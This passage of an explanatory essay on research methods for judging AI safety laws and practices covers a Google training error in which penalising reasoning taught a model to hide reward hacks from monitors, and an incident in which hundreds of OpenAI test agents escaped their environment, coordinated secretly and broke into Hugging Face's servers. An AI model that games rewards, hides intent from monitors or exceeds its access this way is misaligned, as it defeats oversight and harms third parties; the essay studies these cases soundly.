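The first two European dates differ because of an exception for fines, which is set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The later date for older models comes from the European Commission. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly postponed rules for other kinds of AI system and did not change the 10²⁵ threshold or the dates in the table. The Californian definitions and start date come from Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025).

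New York and Illinois have since passed laws that, like California's, cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Comparing models on either side of a line

Regression discontinuity compares units just above and just below a cut-off that decides who is subject to a rule. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to everyone who scores at least 70 in an entrance exam. Students who scored 70 are probably no more able than those who scored 69, since one lucky guess could make the difference. If the students with 70 get clearly better degrees, the scholarship is the likely reason. Comparing all scholarship holders with all other students would mostly reflect differences in ability.

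For an AI law, a researcher would start by recording each model's training computation and an outcome, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model complies with. The next step is to fit one line through the models below the threshold and another through those above it, then extend both lines to the threshold. The estimated effect is the gap between them:

effect = height of the upper line at the threshold − height of the lower line at the threshold

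Suppose larger models comply with more dangerous requests because they are better at following instructions of every kind. Below the threshold, the compliance rate rises steadily with model size from 6 to 18 percent, averaging 12 percent. Just above the threshold, it drops to 14 percent, then rises steadily to 26 percent, averaging 20 percent. The law lowered the rate by 4 points at the threshold, but anyone who compared the two averages would think it had raised the rate by 8 points.

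The European threshold creates only a presumption that a model is covered, so some models below it may be covered and some above it may not be. In that case, the gap in outcomes between models just above and just below the threshold understates the effect of coverage. Dividing the gap by the jump in coverage corrects for this. If 10 percent of models just below the threshold are covered and 90 percent of those just above it are, a gap of 4 points implies an effect of 4 / 0.8 = 5 points.

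This depends on having enough models near the threshold, on developers not steering their models to one side of it, and on nothing else relevant changing there. Even if these conditions hold, the result applies only to models near the threshold. A law could have very little effect on a model that barely qualifies and a large effect on one a hundred times larger.

### Too few models near the thresholds

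In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the number of companies developing models with systemic risk at "a handful". By October 2025, only a few models had passed California's threshold, according to outside analysts' estimates reported by the Carnegie Endowment. More have probably passed it since. But those few models were trained with more than ten times the compute at the European threshold of 10²⁵, so they are of little use for comparing models just above and just below it. Such a comparison depends on how many models lie close to a threshold on each side, and that number is smaller still.

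Regression discontinuity also needs more data than an ordinary comparison, because it estimates the height of each line at the threshold, where the line has models on only one side. If n models are spread evenly over the range up to the threshold, the variance of this estimate is about 4σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the models around the line. A simple average would have a variance of σ²/n, so regression discontinuity needs about four times as many models for the same precision.

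With nine units split five to four, an ordinary comparison of the two groups would have a good chance of detecting an effect of about 2.2 standard deviations. Regression discontinuity would need an effect at least twice as large, or 4.4 standard deviations. If the outcome varied as much as the AI Safety Index's grades for current harms, an effect of that size would be larger than the difference between an F and an A.

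A researcher could compare only the models closest to the threshold, without fitting lines. With two models on each side, there are six ways to choose which two are above the threshold, so the p-value can't fall below one in six.

Outsiders also can't always tell which side of a threshold a model is on, because they have to estimate how much computation many developers used. If an estimate of 8 × 10²⁵ operations could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 4 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶, a range that includes California's threshold. The Commission has better information, because developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But these notifications don't cover models just below the threshold, which are half of the comparison.

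### Staying below a threshold on purpose

Unlike a student, who can't choose to score exactly 70, a developer can choose when to stop training. If the duties are expensive, a company might end a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Models just below the threshold would then come disproportionately from companies that wanted to avoid regulation. If those companies also took less care in other ways, as they might well, comparing models on either side of the threshold would make the law look more effective than it is.

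The usual way to check whether developers are keeping models below a threshold to avoid the law is to count the models on each side. A cluster just below the threshold and a gap just above it suggest that they are. With only a few models, though, a cluster could easily be a coincidence. A company that stopped training early to avoid the law would also have little reason to announce it, so the lack of such announcements is weak evidence that no company has done this.

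The leading companies are the least likely to limit a model's training computation to stay below a legal threshold. They compete to have the best model, and training with a fraction of their rivals' computation would hurt them far more than writing some documents. Deliberately staying below the threshold is more plausible for a smaller company that would gain little from the last few percent of its training run.

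Both laws also make their thresholds less clear-cut, which is good for regulation but makes the thresholds harder for researchers to use. California's total includes later stages of training, so a company can't stay below the threshold by moving computation from the first stage to the last. In Europe, staying below the threshold doesn't guarantee an exemption, since the Commission can still decide that the rules apply.

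Either threshold could change. The Commission must adjust the European one when necessary to keep up with the technology, and from January 2027 the California Department of Technology must advise legislators annually on whether to update SB 53's definitions, as Inside Global Tech reports. Raising a threshold could provide better evidence than the threshold itself. If the EU raised its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, the legal duties would no longer apply to models in between, even though nothing else about them had changed, and researchers could see whether developers kept testing them. The Commission would presumably exempt those models because it thought them less dangerous than before, so a fall in testing would be easier to interpret than a fall in harm.

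### The $500 million line

A company can adjust the size of its training runs more easily than its revenue to stay below a legal threshold. Few companies would turn away customers to stay below $500 million, though one might delay a contract until January. But in any given year there will be very few companies, and possibly none, to compare on either side of the threshold, such as one with revenue of $490 million and another with $510 million, both with a model above 10²⁶ operations. A successful AI company can also grow so quickly that its revenue is near the threshold for only a few months.

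To find enough companies, a researcher would have to widen the range, perhaps from $50 million to $50 billion. The researcher would then be comparing start-ups with some of the largest companies in the world, which differ in how many safety researchers, lawyers and users they have, and in how closely journalists watch them. In principle the fitted lines account for differences that grow smoothly with revenue, but a handful of companies is too few to determine what shape those lines should have.

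Other rules overlap with California's. A model above 10²⁶ operations is far above the European threshold, so if its developer offers it in Europe, the comparison shows only what SB 53 adds to the AI Act. The New York and Illinois laws may apply to many of the same companies, so a difference at California's threshold could be the combined effect of all three state laws.

### Before and after a deadline

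A legal deadline allows a simpler comparison, between the same companies before and after it, but companies know the date long in advance and can act early. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Zhu's collection of frameworks shows a similar pattern, with five of the twelve companies making their latest revision in the four months before European enforcement began. This doesn't prove that the deadline prompted the revisions, since Anthropic revises its framework often and would probably have had a recent version anyway.

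Suppose a company's models comply with 30 percent of dangerous requests in the year before anyone expects a law. As the deadline approaches, the company improves its safeguards and the rate falls to 22 percent, then to 20 percent after the deadline. Comparing the last month before the deadline with the first month after it would show a drop of about 2 points, although the law may have caused the full 10-point drop. Starting the comparison a year earlier would include the effect of the preparations, but also the effects of every new model, training method and type of attack that appeared during that year.

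August 2, 2026, one of the three European dates, added enforcement powers to duties that had already existed for a year. The European Commission could now demand access to models, issue fines and order a model's withdrawal. Its AI Office had spent the previous year discussing with developers how to meet the duties. The Commission expected these discussions to continue, and said that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Comparing July with September 2026 would therefore show only the effect of a more credible threat of enforcement.

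August 2, 2025 is a more promising cut-off, based on release date rather than computation. A model released the day before has two more years to comply than one released the day after. But companies can control a release date even more easily than computation. A company with a nearly finished model had a good reason to hurry to release it before that date, and hurrying alone may make a model less safe. Much of what the law requires also applies to the whole company in practice. For example, a team hired to test new models will probably examine older ones too.

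A before-and-after comparison needs companies unaffected by the law to show what would have happened without it, as in difference-in-differences. There are few such companies in AI. Developers release most of their major models worldwide, so a safeguard added for Europe or California usually protects users in Brazil and Japan too. Researchers therefore can't use those users' experience to learn what the model would have been like without the law. Developers that neither law covers tend to be small or far from the frontier.

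A delayed or modified release in one region would help researchers learn which safety practices work. For example, a company might add a filter to its European service months before adding it elsewhere. Researchers could then compare how often users in each region get dangerous answers, as long as determined users can't connect through another country.

### Signing the EU Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which is voluntary. Signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. (The EU has a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. The more than 180 signatories in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* signed that one.)

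The EU AI Act also covers developers that didn't sign the EU's Code of Practice, and they have to show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. Comparing them with developers that signed can therefore show at most what signing adds to the effect of the law.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the Commission, so the comparison group is also small. If eight of nine companies had signed and the ninth had the worst safety record, the p-value would still be one in nine. Companies also chose whether to sign. A company that already does most of what the Code requires has to change the least, so signatories would probably have been safer on average than non-signatories even without the Code.

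The AI Safety Index is a poor measure of the effect of signing the Code. The Code is one of the index's indicators for information sharing, so signing can raise a company's overall grade even if nothing else changes.

A narrower outcome, such as whether developers publish tests for manipulation, would be better. The Code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Many developers were already testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons before the Code existed, but manipulation has had less attention. If signatories began publishing manipulation tests soon after signing and other developers did not, the Code would be a likely reason. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation to its framework, which is consistent with the Code having an effect, but one company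 might easily have done so anyway.

### Mistral and European law

Mistral, the leading European AI company, came last in the AI Safety Index with 0.33 points out of 4.3. The Future of Life Institute calls this "European dissonance", because the EU is a leader in regulating AI safety. Some readers will conclude that European law doesn't work.

Mistral's low grade is probably not a fluke. The company didn't return the survey, which may have lowered its grade, but it also did poorly in a study that doesn't depend on surveys or reviewers. Emmerson and colleagues tested models from nine developers on the four risks in the EU Code, and Mistral had the lowest score on all four. For weapons, it scored 9.4 out of 100, compared with 85.7 for Anthropic.

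The AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever their developers are based, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have to comply with it, as Mistral does. Mistral's last place and the other three companies' places at the top aren't evidence for or against the law, since comparing companies under the same law can't show what happens without it.

The index's timing also makes it a poor test of the Act. Its evidence ends on June 3, 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone, and any Mistral model released before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. The Future of Life Institute had never graded Mistral before, so readers can't tell from the index whether the company had improved since the Act's rules took effect, and its grade might have been even lower without them.

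The next editions of the index will be more informative, because this year's grade is a baseline from just before enforcement. If Mistral publishes a framework and starts reporting dangerous-capability tests over the next year, plausible reasons would include the Commission's new powers and embarrassment at coming last. To separate the two, a researcher could check whether Mistral improved mainly on what the Act requires or also on things that only the index grades, such as its position on superintelligence.

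### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Some government decisions are much easier to study than the AI Act and SB 53, which are hard to evaluate because there are so few units to compare. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, for example, affected a great many people at once, while people in neighbouring countries could still use it. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied what happened to the output of ChatGPT users after the ban.

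Difference-in-differences suits such an event well because researchers can compare the change in Italy with the change in a neighbouring country over the same weeks. With thousands of users in each country, chance could hardly explain a large gap. The main sources of error would be another event in only one of the countries during those weeks, such as a public holiday, and users who got around the ban, whose activity would make the estimate too small.

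A ban on a product shows what people do without it, but not whether the developer would have made it safer under different rules. If scams in Italy had fallen during the ban, this would suggest that ChatGPT had helped scammers, but it wouldn't show which safeguard would have stopped them. Evidence about a safety practice at OpenAI would still have come from only one company, however many Italians used the product.

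Researchers could use the same design to study a single safeguard. If a regulator ordered one company to block one kind of request in one country from a set date, they could compare complaints or fraud reports there with those in similar countries. They would learn what that safeguard did at that company, which is more than they are likely to learn about any safeguard from SB 53's thresholds.

### California's incident reports

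SB 53 could also help by producing data on harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as an attempt to generate evidence for future policy while letting companies design their own safety practices. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, each report must give the incident's date, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

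So far, outside researchers have had nothing from these reports to analyse. Companies file them confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The first annual report to the legislature is due on January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none as filed yet.

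In the best-known incident of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. Mission Local reports that a state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under California's SB 53. OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes from test environments within days, and none of these events triggered the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes, which are too rare to study statistically. According to the California Assembly (2025), the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

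Even with more reports, researchers couldn't use them to compare incidents before and after SB 53, or between developers above and below its thresholds. The duty to report began with the law, so there are no equivalent figures from before 2026, and developers outside the law don't have to report. Researchers would need a measure of harm that covers all developers and includes earlier years, such as insurance claims or police records that note the use of AI.

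California may widen its duty to report incidents. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes that could include broader incident reporting and mandatory independent checks (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In November, the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI has also asked for a tougher law. Requiring reports of incidents like the Hugging Face attack would provide far more data, but the number of reports would jump when the definition changed, even if AI had become no more dangerous. If the Office of Emergency Services also published how many of the new reports would have qualified under the old definition, researchers could distinguish the effect of the new definition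 from a real increase in danger.

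## A training error at Google as a natural experiment

The European and Californian laws cover too few companies to show much about any one safety practice. But a single company does many training runs, and now and then a mistake makes one differ from the rest. Google described such a mistake in October 2026. During a small training run, a penalty meant to stop a model from reward hacking also acted on its written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. By the end of the run, the model wrote much less about hacking but did not hack any less.

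Developers want a model's written reasoning to be candid because they use it to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI found in 2025 that reasoning models often say outright that they plan to cheat, sometimes in the words "Let's hack", and that a second AI model can read the reasoning and flag such plans. Developers have to decide whether to penalise models for writing these plans. A penalty might teach a model not to cheat, or it might only teach the model not to mention cheating in its reasoning. Google's policy is not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the training error as an example of why.

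### How a penalty can teach silence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose an attempt earns 1 point if it passes the tests, and that honest attempts pass 60 percent of the time while hacks always pass. The program subtracts 1 point when it detects a hack, but it can detect one only if the model has written about it.

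| Type of attempt | Average score if the program sees the reasoning | Average score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hack the model writes about | 0 | 1 |
| Hack the model doesn't write about | 1 | 1 |

When the reasoning is visible, honest work scores higher than a hack the model discloses in its reasoning, but a hack it doesn't mention scores higher than either. Leaving the hack out gives the model no advantage if the reasoning is hidden.

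### What the percentages measure

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares the start of the run with its end, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage. Over the run, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, while hacking-related terms became 61 percent less common. The share of reward hacks that happened silently rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

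The 61 percent fall is in the use of certain words, not in the number of hacks the model discussed openly. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, about 11 times silently and 89 times openly. If hacks increased as much as the features associated with them, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only about 10 percent. The model apparently still mentioned most of its hacks, but in fewer or milder words.

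Counting words is a crude way to measure openness. A model that writes "I'll return the expected values directly" has disclosed its plan without using an obvious term for cheating. If Google's method counted such cases as silent, the true rise in silent hacking was smaller. A model may also use hacking terms when it considers a hack and decides against it, so part of the 61 percent could be a loss of honest deliberation. Google's other measure can mistake legitimate solutions for hacks when they share features with hacks.

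### The run without the penalty

A change during one run could have an innocent explanation. Models often become more concise as they train, for example, and a more concise model would use fewer words of every kind. Google therefore looked at a comparable run after it had removed the scoring program's view of the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes the case a small difference-in-differences study:

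effect on mentions of hacking ≈ (−61%) − (about 0%) = about −61%

The comparison supports the claim that the penalty made the model less open. It gives much less support to the claim that the penalty made the model hack more, because the second run's finding concerns what the model wrote. The 26 percent rise could simply be due to the model getting better at finding loopholes.

The two "comparable" runs may also have differed in ways other than the error. The second run came after a correction, and engineers who correct one fault often change other things at the same time. Even a setting that seems unrelated can matter. Researchers at UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) compared two training runs in which models learned to hack despite instructions not to. One run included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its starting version. The model's reasoning matched its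 hacking only in the run without the penalty. If Google's two runs differed in a setting like this, the effect of the error could be smaller than it looks. The best check would be to repeat the first run with only the view of the reasoning removed.

### Why an accident can be better evidence than a choice

If Google had penalised the reasoning deliberately, it would probably have done so for a model whose reasoning already looked worrying, and that model's existing tendency to hack would have been a confounder. The accidental penalty avoids this problem because it was not a response to the model's behaviour.

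But accidents don't happen at random either. They are more likely in rushed or poorly reviewed work, and a team that accidentally exposes the reasoning to the scoring program may also have written tests that are easy to cheat. If both Google runs used the same tasks, such tests would affect the amount of hacking in both, so they are less of a problem for measuring the change in openness than for measuring the overall level of hacking.

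The way a company finds its errors can also bias the results. An engineer who finds an error by reading the code would find it whatever its effect. But if someone investigates because a model's reasoning has become suspiciously clean, the company will mostly find errors that had large effects. Google wrote that it had analysed an existing run to estimate the effect of training on reasoning, which is consistent with either case.

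In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, proposes a test that avoids this bias. The test is to take random attempts from training, alter only the reasoning, and check whether the score changes. If it does, the scoring program has access to the reasoning. The test finds the fault whether or not the model has learned to hide anything.

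Google's decision to publish is another source of selection bias. Google used this result to defend an existing policy, and a finding of no effect would have been less useful. The run also didn't contribute to any released model, so Google could report a large effect without admitting that any customer's model was less trustworthy. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason not to treat them as typical of what such errors do.

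### Thousands of transcripts, two runs

The passage that Cheng quotes gives no sample size, but unless Google examined very few transcripts, the rise in silent hacking is too large to be sampling error. With only 100 hacks from each end of the run, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 25-point rise would be about 14 to 37 points. With 1,000 from each end, it would be about 22 to 29.

Those intervals describe one run. Another run with the same settings would give somewhat different results, because chance affects many steps of training, such as the order of the tasks. More transcripts from the same run don't reduce this variation, just as studying more models from one company can't replace studying more companies. Suppose the share of silent hacks has a standard deviation of 5 points between otherwise identical runs. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about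 7 points, however many transcripts there are, and a 25-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If the standard deviation between runs were 15 points, the same gap could easily arise by chance.

Only more runs can show which is closer to the truth. The smallest possible p-value in a permutation test is one in two with one penalised run and one comparison run, but one in 20 with 19 comparison runs. A developer may already have records of that many similar runs, so using more runs is far more practical than finding 19 more frontier companies.

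More training runs at Google would not show whether the penalty affects other developers' models in the same way. Cheng reports that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so they might also learn more quickly to leave things out. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties in Gemini seem to come from the early stages of training, before reinforcement learning. They did not claim this for other model families, and warned that it might change in future versions of Gemini. The penalty's effect might also differ across model families and versions.

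The effect of training against reasoning also depends on the task. Redwood Research distinguishes a model's tendency to write down its thinking from its need to do so to solve the problem, and expects such training to affect mostly the tendency. If so, a penalty would hide simple hacks more easily than complicated ones, which a model has to work out in writing.

### Similar errors at Anthropic and OpenAI

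Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once. According to Redwood Research, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the scoring system in about 8 percent of training episodes, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate fault exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01 percent of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also visible to the scoring system, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this.

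Checking 100 random episodes would almost certainly have revealed the larger error, since the chance of missing it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1 percent chance of revealing the smaller one. Companies that rely on spot checks will therefore know little about the effects of small errors, which could still matter if they come late in training.

It is uncertain how much these errors changed Claude. Ryan, a writer at Redwood Research, guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their thinking into their written reasoning than OpenAI's do, but that the errors aren't the main cause. He thinks a more likely cause is that Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its answers, so training on the answers changes the reasoning too. That would confound any comparison of the two companies.

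A comparison within Claude may be more useful. According to an account quoted in a reader's comment on the article, the larger error occurred only in training on computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of scientific and technical tasks. Researchers could test whether Claude's reasoning is less open on those tasks than on programming, where the error did not occur. They would have to allow for ordinary differences between the tasks, ideally by making the same comparison in an earlier model trained without the error. They might also underestimate the effect, because a habit that Claude learned in office work could spread to programming.

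Redwood Research's article praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. But OpenAI had its own accidents, which it disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability (how well an observer can tell what a model is doing), though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern that the accidents would otherwise have caused.

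OpenAI's result shows that at least one company will publish a finding of little or no effect, but the finding was also convenient, since many people were using the models. Google reported a large effect in a model that nobody used. We would expect this pattern if companies preferred to publish what harmed them least, but the difference in how much pressure was put on the reasoning explains it at least as well. OpenAI described its accidental grading as limited, and still expects monitorability to get worse with enough pressure.

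Comparing the affected models with GPT-5.5 wouldn't settle whether the error made them harder to monitor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A newer model could therefore be harder to monitor than an older one even if only the older one had the error.

### OpenAI's deliberate experiment

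The best reason to believe that Google's penalty caused the silence is that OpenAI had already produced the same effect on purpose. In 2025 its researchers applied strong supervision to models' reasoning and found that the models could learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. According to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, this supervision sometimes improved performance in the short run but didn't eliminate all misbehaviour. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning of frontier models.

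The two studies have different weaknesses. OpenAI's researchers decided which models to penalise, so the reasons for the penalty couldn't confound the result, but they might have applied more pressure than a developer normally would. Google's penalty came from ordinary training work, but its comparison run was less tightly controlled. Matching results from two companies with different models and staff are far stronger evidence than another thousand transcripts from either one.

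### Practices that vary inside one company

Natural experiments of this kind can test practices that differ between a company's own training runs or conversations. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the effects of initial training, model architecture, reinforcement learning and data written by other models. It measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write, both of which are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. It found that reinforcement learning and model-written data can increase a model's control over its reasoning, and that better initial training improves its ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

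Choices made after release can vary too. Suppose human reviewers check suspicious accounts in the order they arrive, and the team runs out of time each evening. Accounts that arrive just before the cut-off are reviewed that night, while very similar ones wait until morning. If the waiting accounts are used for more fraud overnight, the company learns how much fraud prompt review prevents. It could learn the same from a deliberate trial, but it already has records of the overnight backlog.

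Researchers can't make such a comparison for a company's board structure, because the same board is responsible for every model and conversation. Whistleblowing policies are only slightly easier to study. A company might open a confidential reporting line to employees a year before it includes contractors, and a researcher could then compare how often each group reports problems. But employees and contractors work on the same models, so the researcher couldn't compare the harm from models with and without the policy.

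Google's error is evidence about what happens when a scoring program penalises reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often a company's rule against doing so prevents it. OpenAI had such a rule and still graded some reasoning by accident. Judging how well the rule works is difficult because a researcher would need to know how many other errors it had prevented, and companies have no record of those.

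## Tracing the causes of one incident: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in breaking into Hugging Face's servers. Google could learn something from its training error by comparing it with a second, similar run, but there is no such comparison for this attack, and nobody can rerun that week with one safeguard added.

Process tracing suits this situation because it tests rival explanations within a single case. The evidence is also unusually rich. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

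### From a hacking test to a real attack

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. In each exercise, an agent has to use one specified flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some of the exercises are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to find out what the models could do without them.

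The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advise that it can continue |
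| July 5–6 | After an outage, OpenAI repairs the shared software service that the agents had misused, which also erases their messages |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| July 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials online and shares them |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
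| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents with the attack |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

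### What the investigators saw

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no fee, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

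Process tracing depends on how complete such records are, because missing evidence counts against an explanation only if investigators would have found that evidence had it existed. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts, which covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random, looked in this set for the agent that wrote each one, and found it for 99. The set's true coverage could plausibly be as low as 95 percent, which is still good for an event of this size.

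The investigation's scope was much narrower than its data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review period as July 7 to 13. The period formally began on June 26, but nearly all the material dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, on topics such as the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and their attempts at concealment. They left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well the company responded, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also couldn't experiment on the research model, because OpenAI had blocked all access to it, even for its own researchers.

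### Four tests for an explanation

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test by how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. Suppose a laptop disappears from an office overnight and the manager suspects the guard.

Evidence about the guard's finances is a straw in the wind. Money troubles would make the guard's guilt slightly more likely and a healthy bank balance slightly less likely, but neither would prove it or rule it out.

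Checking whether the guard was in the building that night is a hoop test, so called because an explanation has to jump through the hoop to remain possible. The test clears a guard who was abroad but leaves one who was on duty as a suspect, along with everyone else who was there.

Finding the laptop in the guard's locker would be a smoking gun, meaning strong evidence that the guard stole it. Not finding it there would do little to clear the guard, since a thief could have sold the laptop before the search.

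A doubly decisive test shows whether a hypothesis is true or false, but the evidence it needs is rarely available. If the office has only one exit and a camera there clearly recorded whoever carried the laptop out, the recording will show whether it was the guard, and identifying the thief will rule out everyone else.

### Answer keys or scoring rules

Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with their exercises. Their motive may have been to steal answer keys, or to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. (An agent's motive here means the purpose it gives in its written reasoning, whatever else is going on inside the model.) The motive matters for prevention because keeping solutions off the internet would help against agents looking for answers, but would do little about agents trying to find out how a scoring program works.

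OpenAI's technical report describes agents that were trying to find solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded in their report that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer.

The simplest version of the answer-key explanation is that agents attacked Hugging Face to steal their flags. It fails a hoop test, because it requires that the agents didn't already have them. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that most agents had their flags, and that in many cases they were still attacking Hugging Face days later. A broader version of the explanation survives, because the agents expected the scorer to check that they had also used the specified flaw, so a worked solution showing how to use it would still have been valuable.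 Many agents were already confident that their exercise had no such solution, which weakens the broader version without ruling it out.

The scoring explanation holds only if the agents thought they still had something to find out about the scoring, and they did. Agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing, but their mistaken belief could still explain why they carried it out.

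The strongest evidence that interest in the scorer led agents to attack Hugging Face comes from before the attack. Some agents risked failing their own exercise by running experiments just to find out how the scorer ran and report it to the others. An agent interested only in answers would have had little reason to do that. But those experiments took place inside OpenAI's systems, so although they show that agents on the board cared about the scorer, they don't show that this is why agents went to Hugging Face.

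For that, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. These figures barely help to separate the two explanations, since at least 86 agents must have received both labels. The model's labels for each agent's main motive are more useful, with the scorer first for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts first for about 30 percent. However, the investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, and an old transcript can serve either purpose, because it may contain a solution or reveal how the scorer treated one. The 60–30 split therefore favours the scorer explanation somewhat but doesn't settle the question.

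The two explanations also do not cover everything. The same labels show 66 agents interested in gaining credentials or shared computing resources, 44 exploring opportunistically and 21 wanting to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues write that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Some may have joined mostly because so many others had.

The records contain no doubly decisive test, but an experiment might provide one. Researchers could rerun the exercises in a sealed copy of the environment and tell half of the agents exactly how the scorer works, including the check the original agents anticipated, without giving them any solutions. The scoring explanation would be right if those agents did not attack an imitation Hugging Face, and wrong if they attacked it as often as the rest. The experiment would require the research model, or one that behaves very much like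 it.

### Turning evidence into odds

The four tests are special cases of Bayes' rule, which shows how far a piece of evidence should change the odds between two explanations:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under one explanation ÷ its probability under the other)

The table uses invented probabilities to show how the tests differ.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is right | Chance if it is wrong | Odds multiply by, if found | Odds multiply by, if not found |
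|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.05 |
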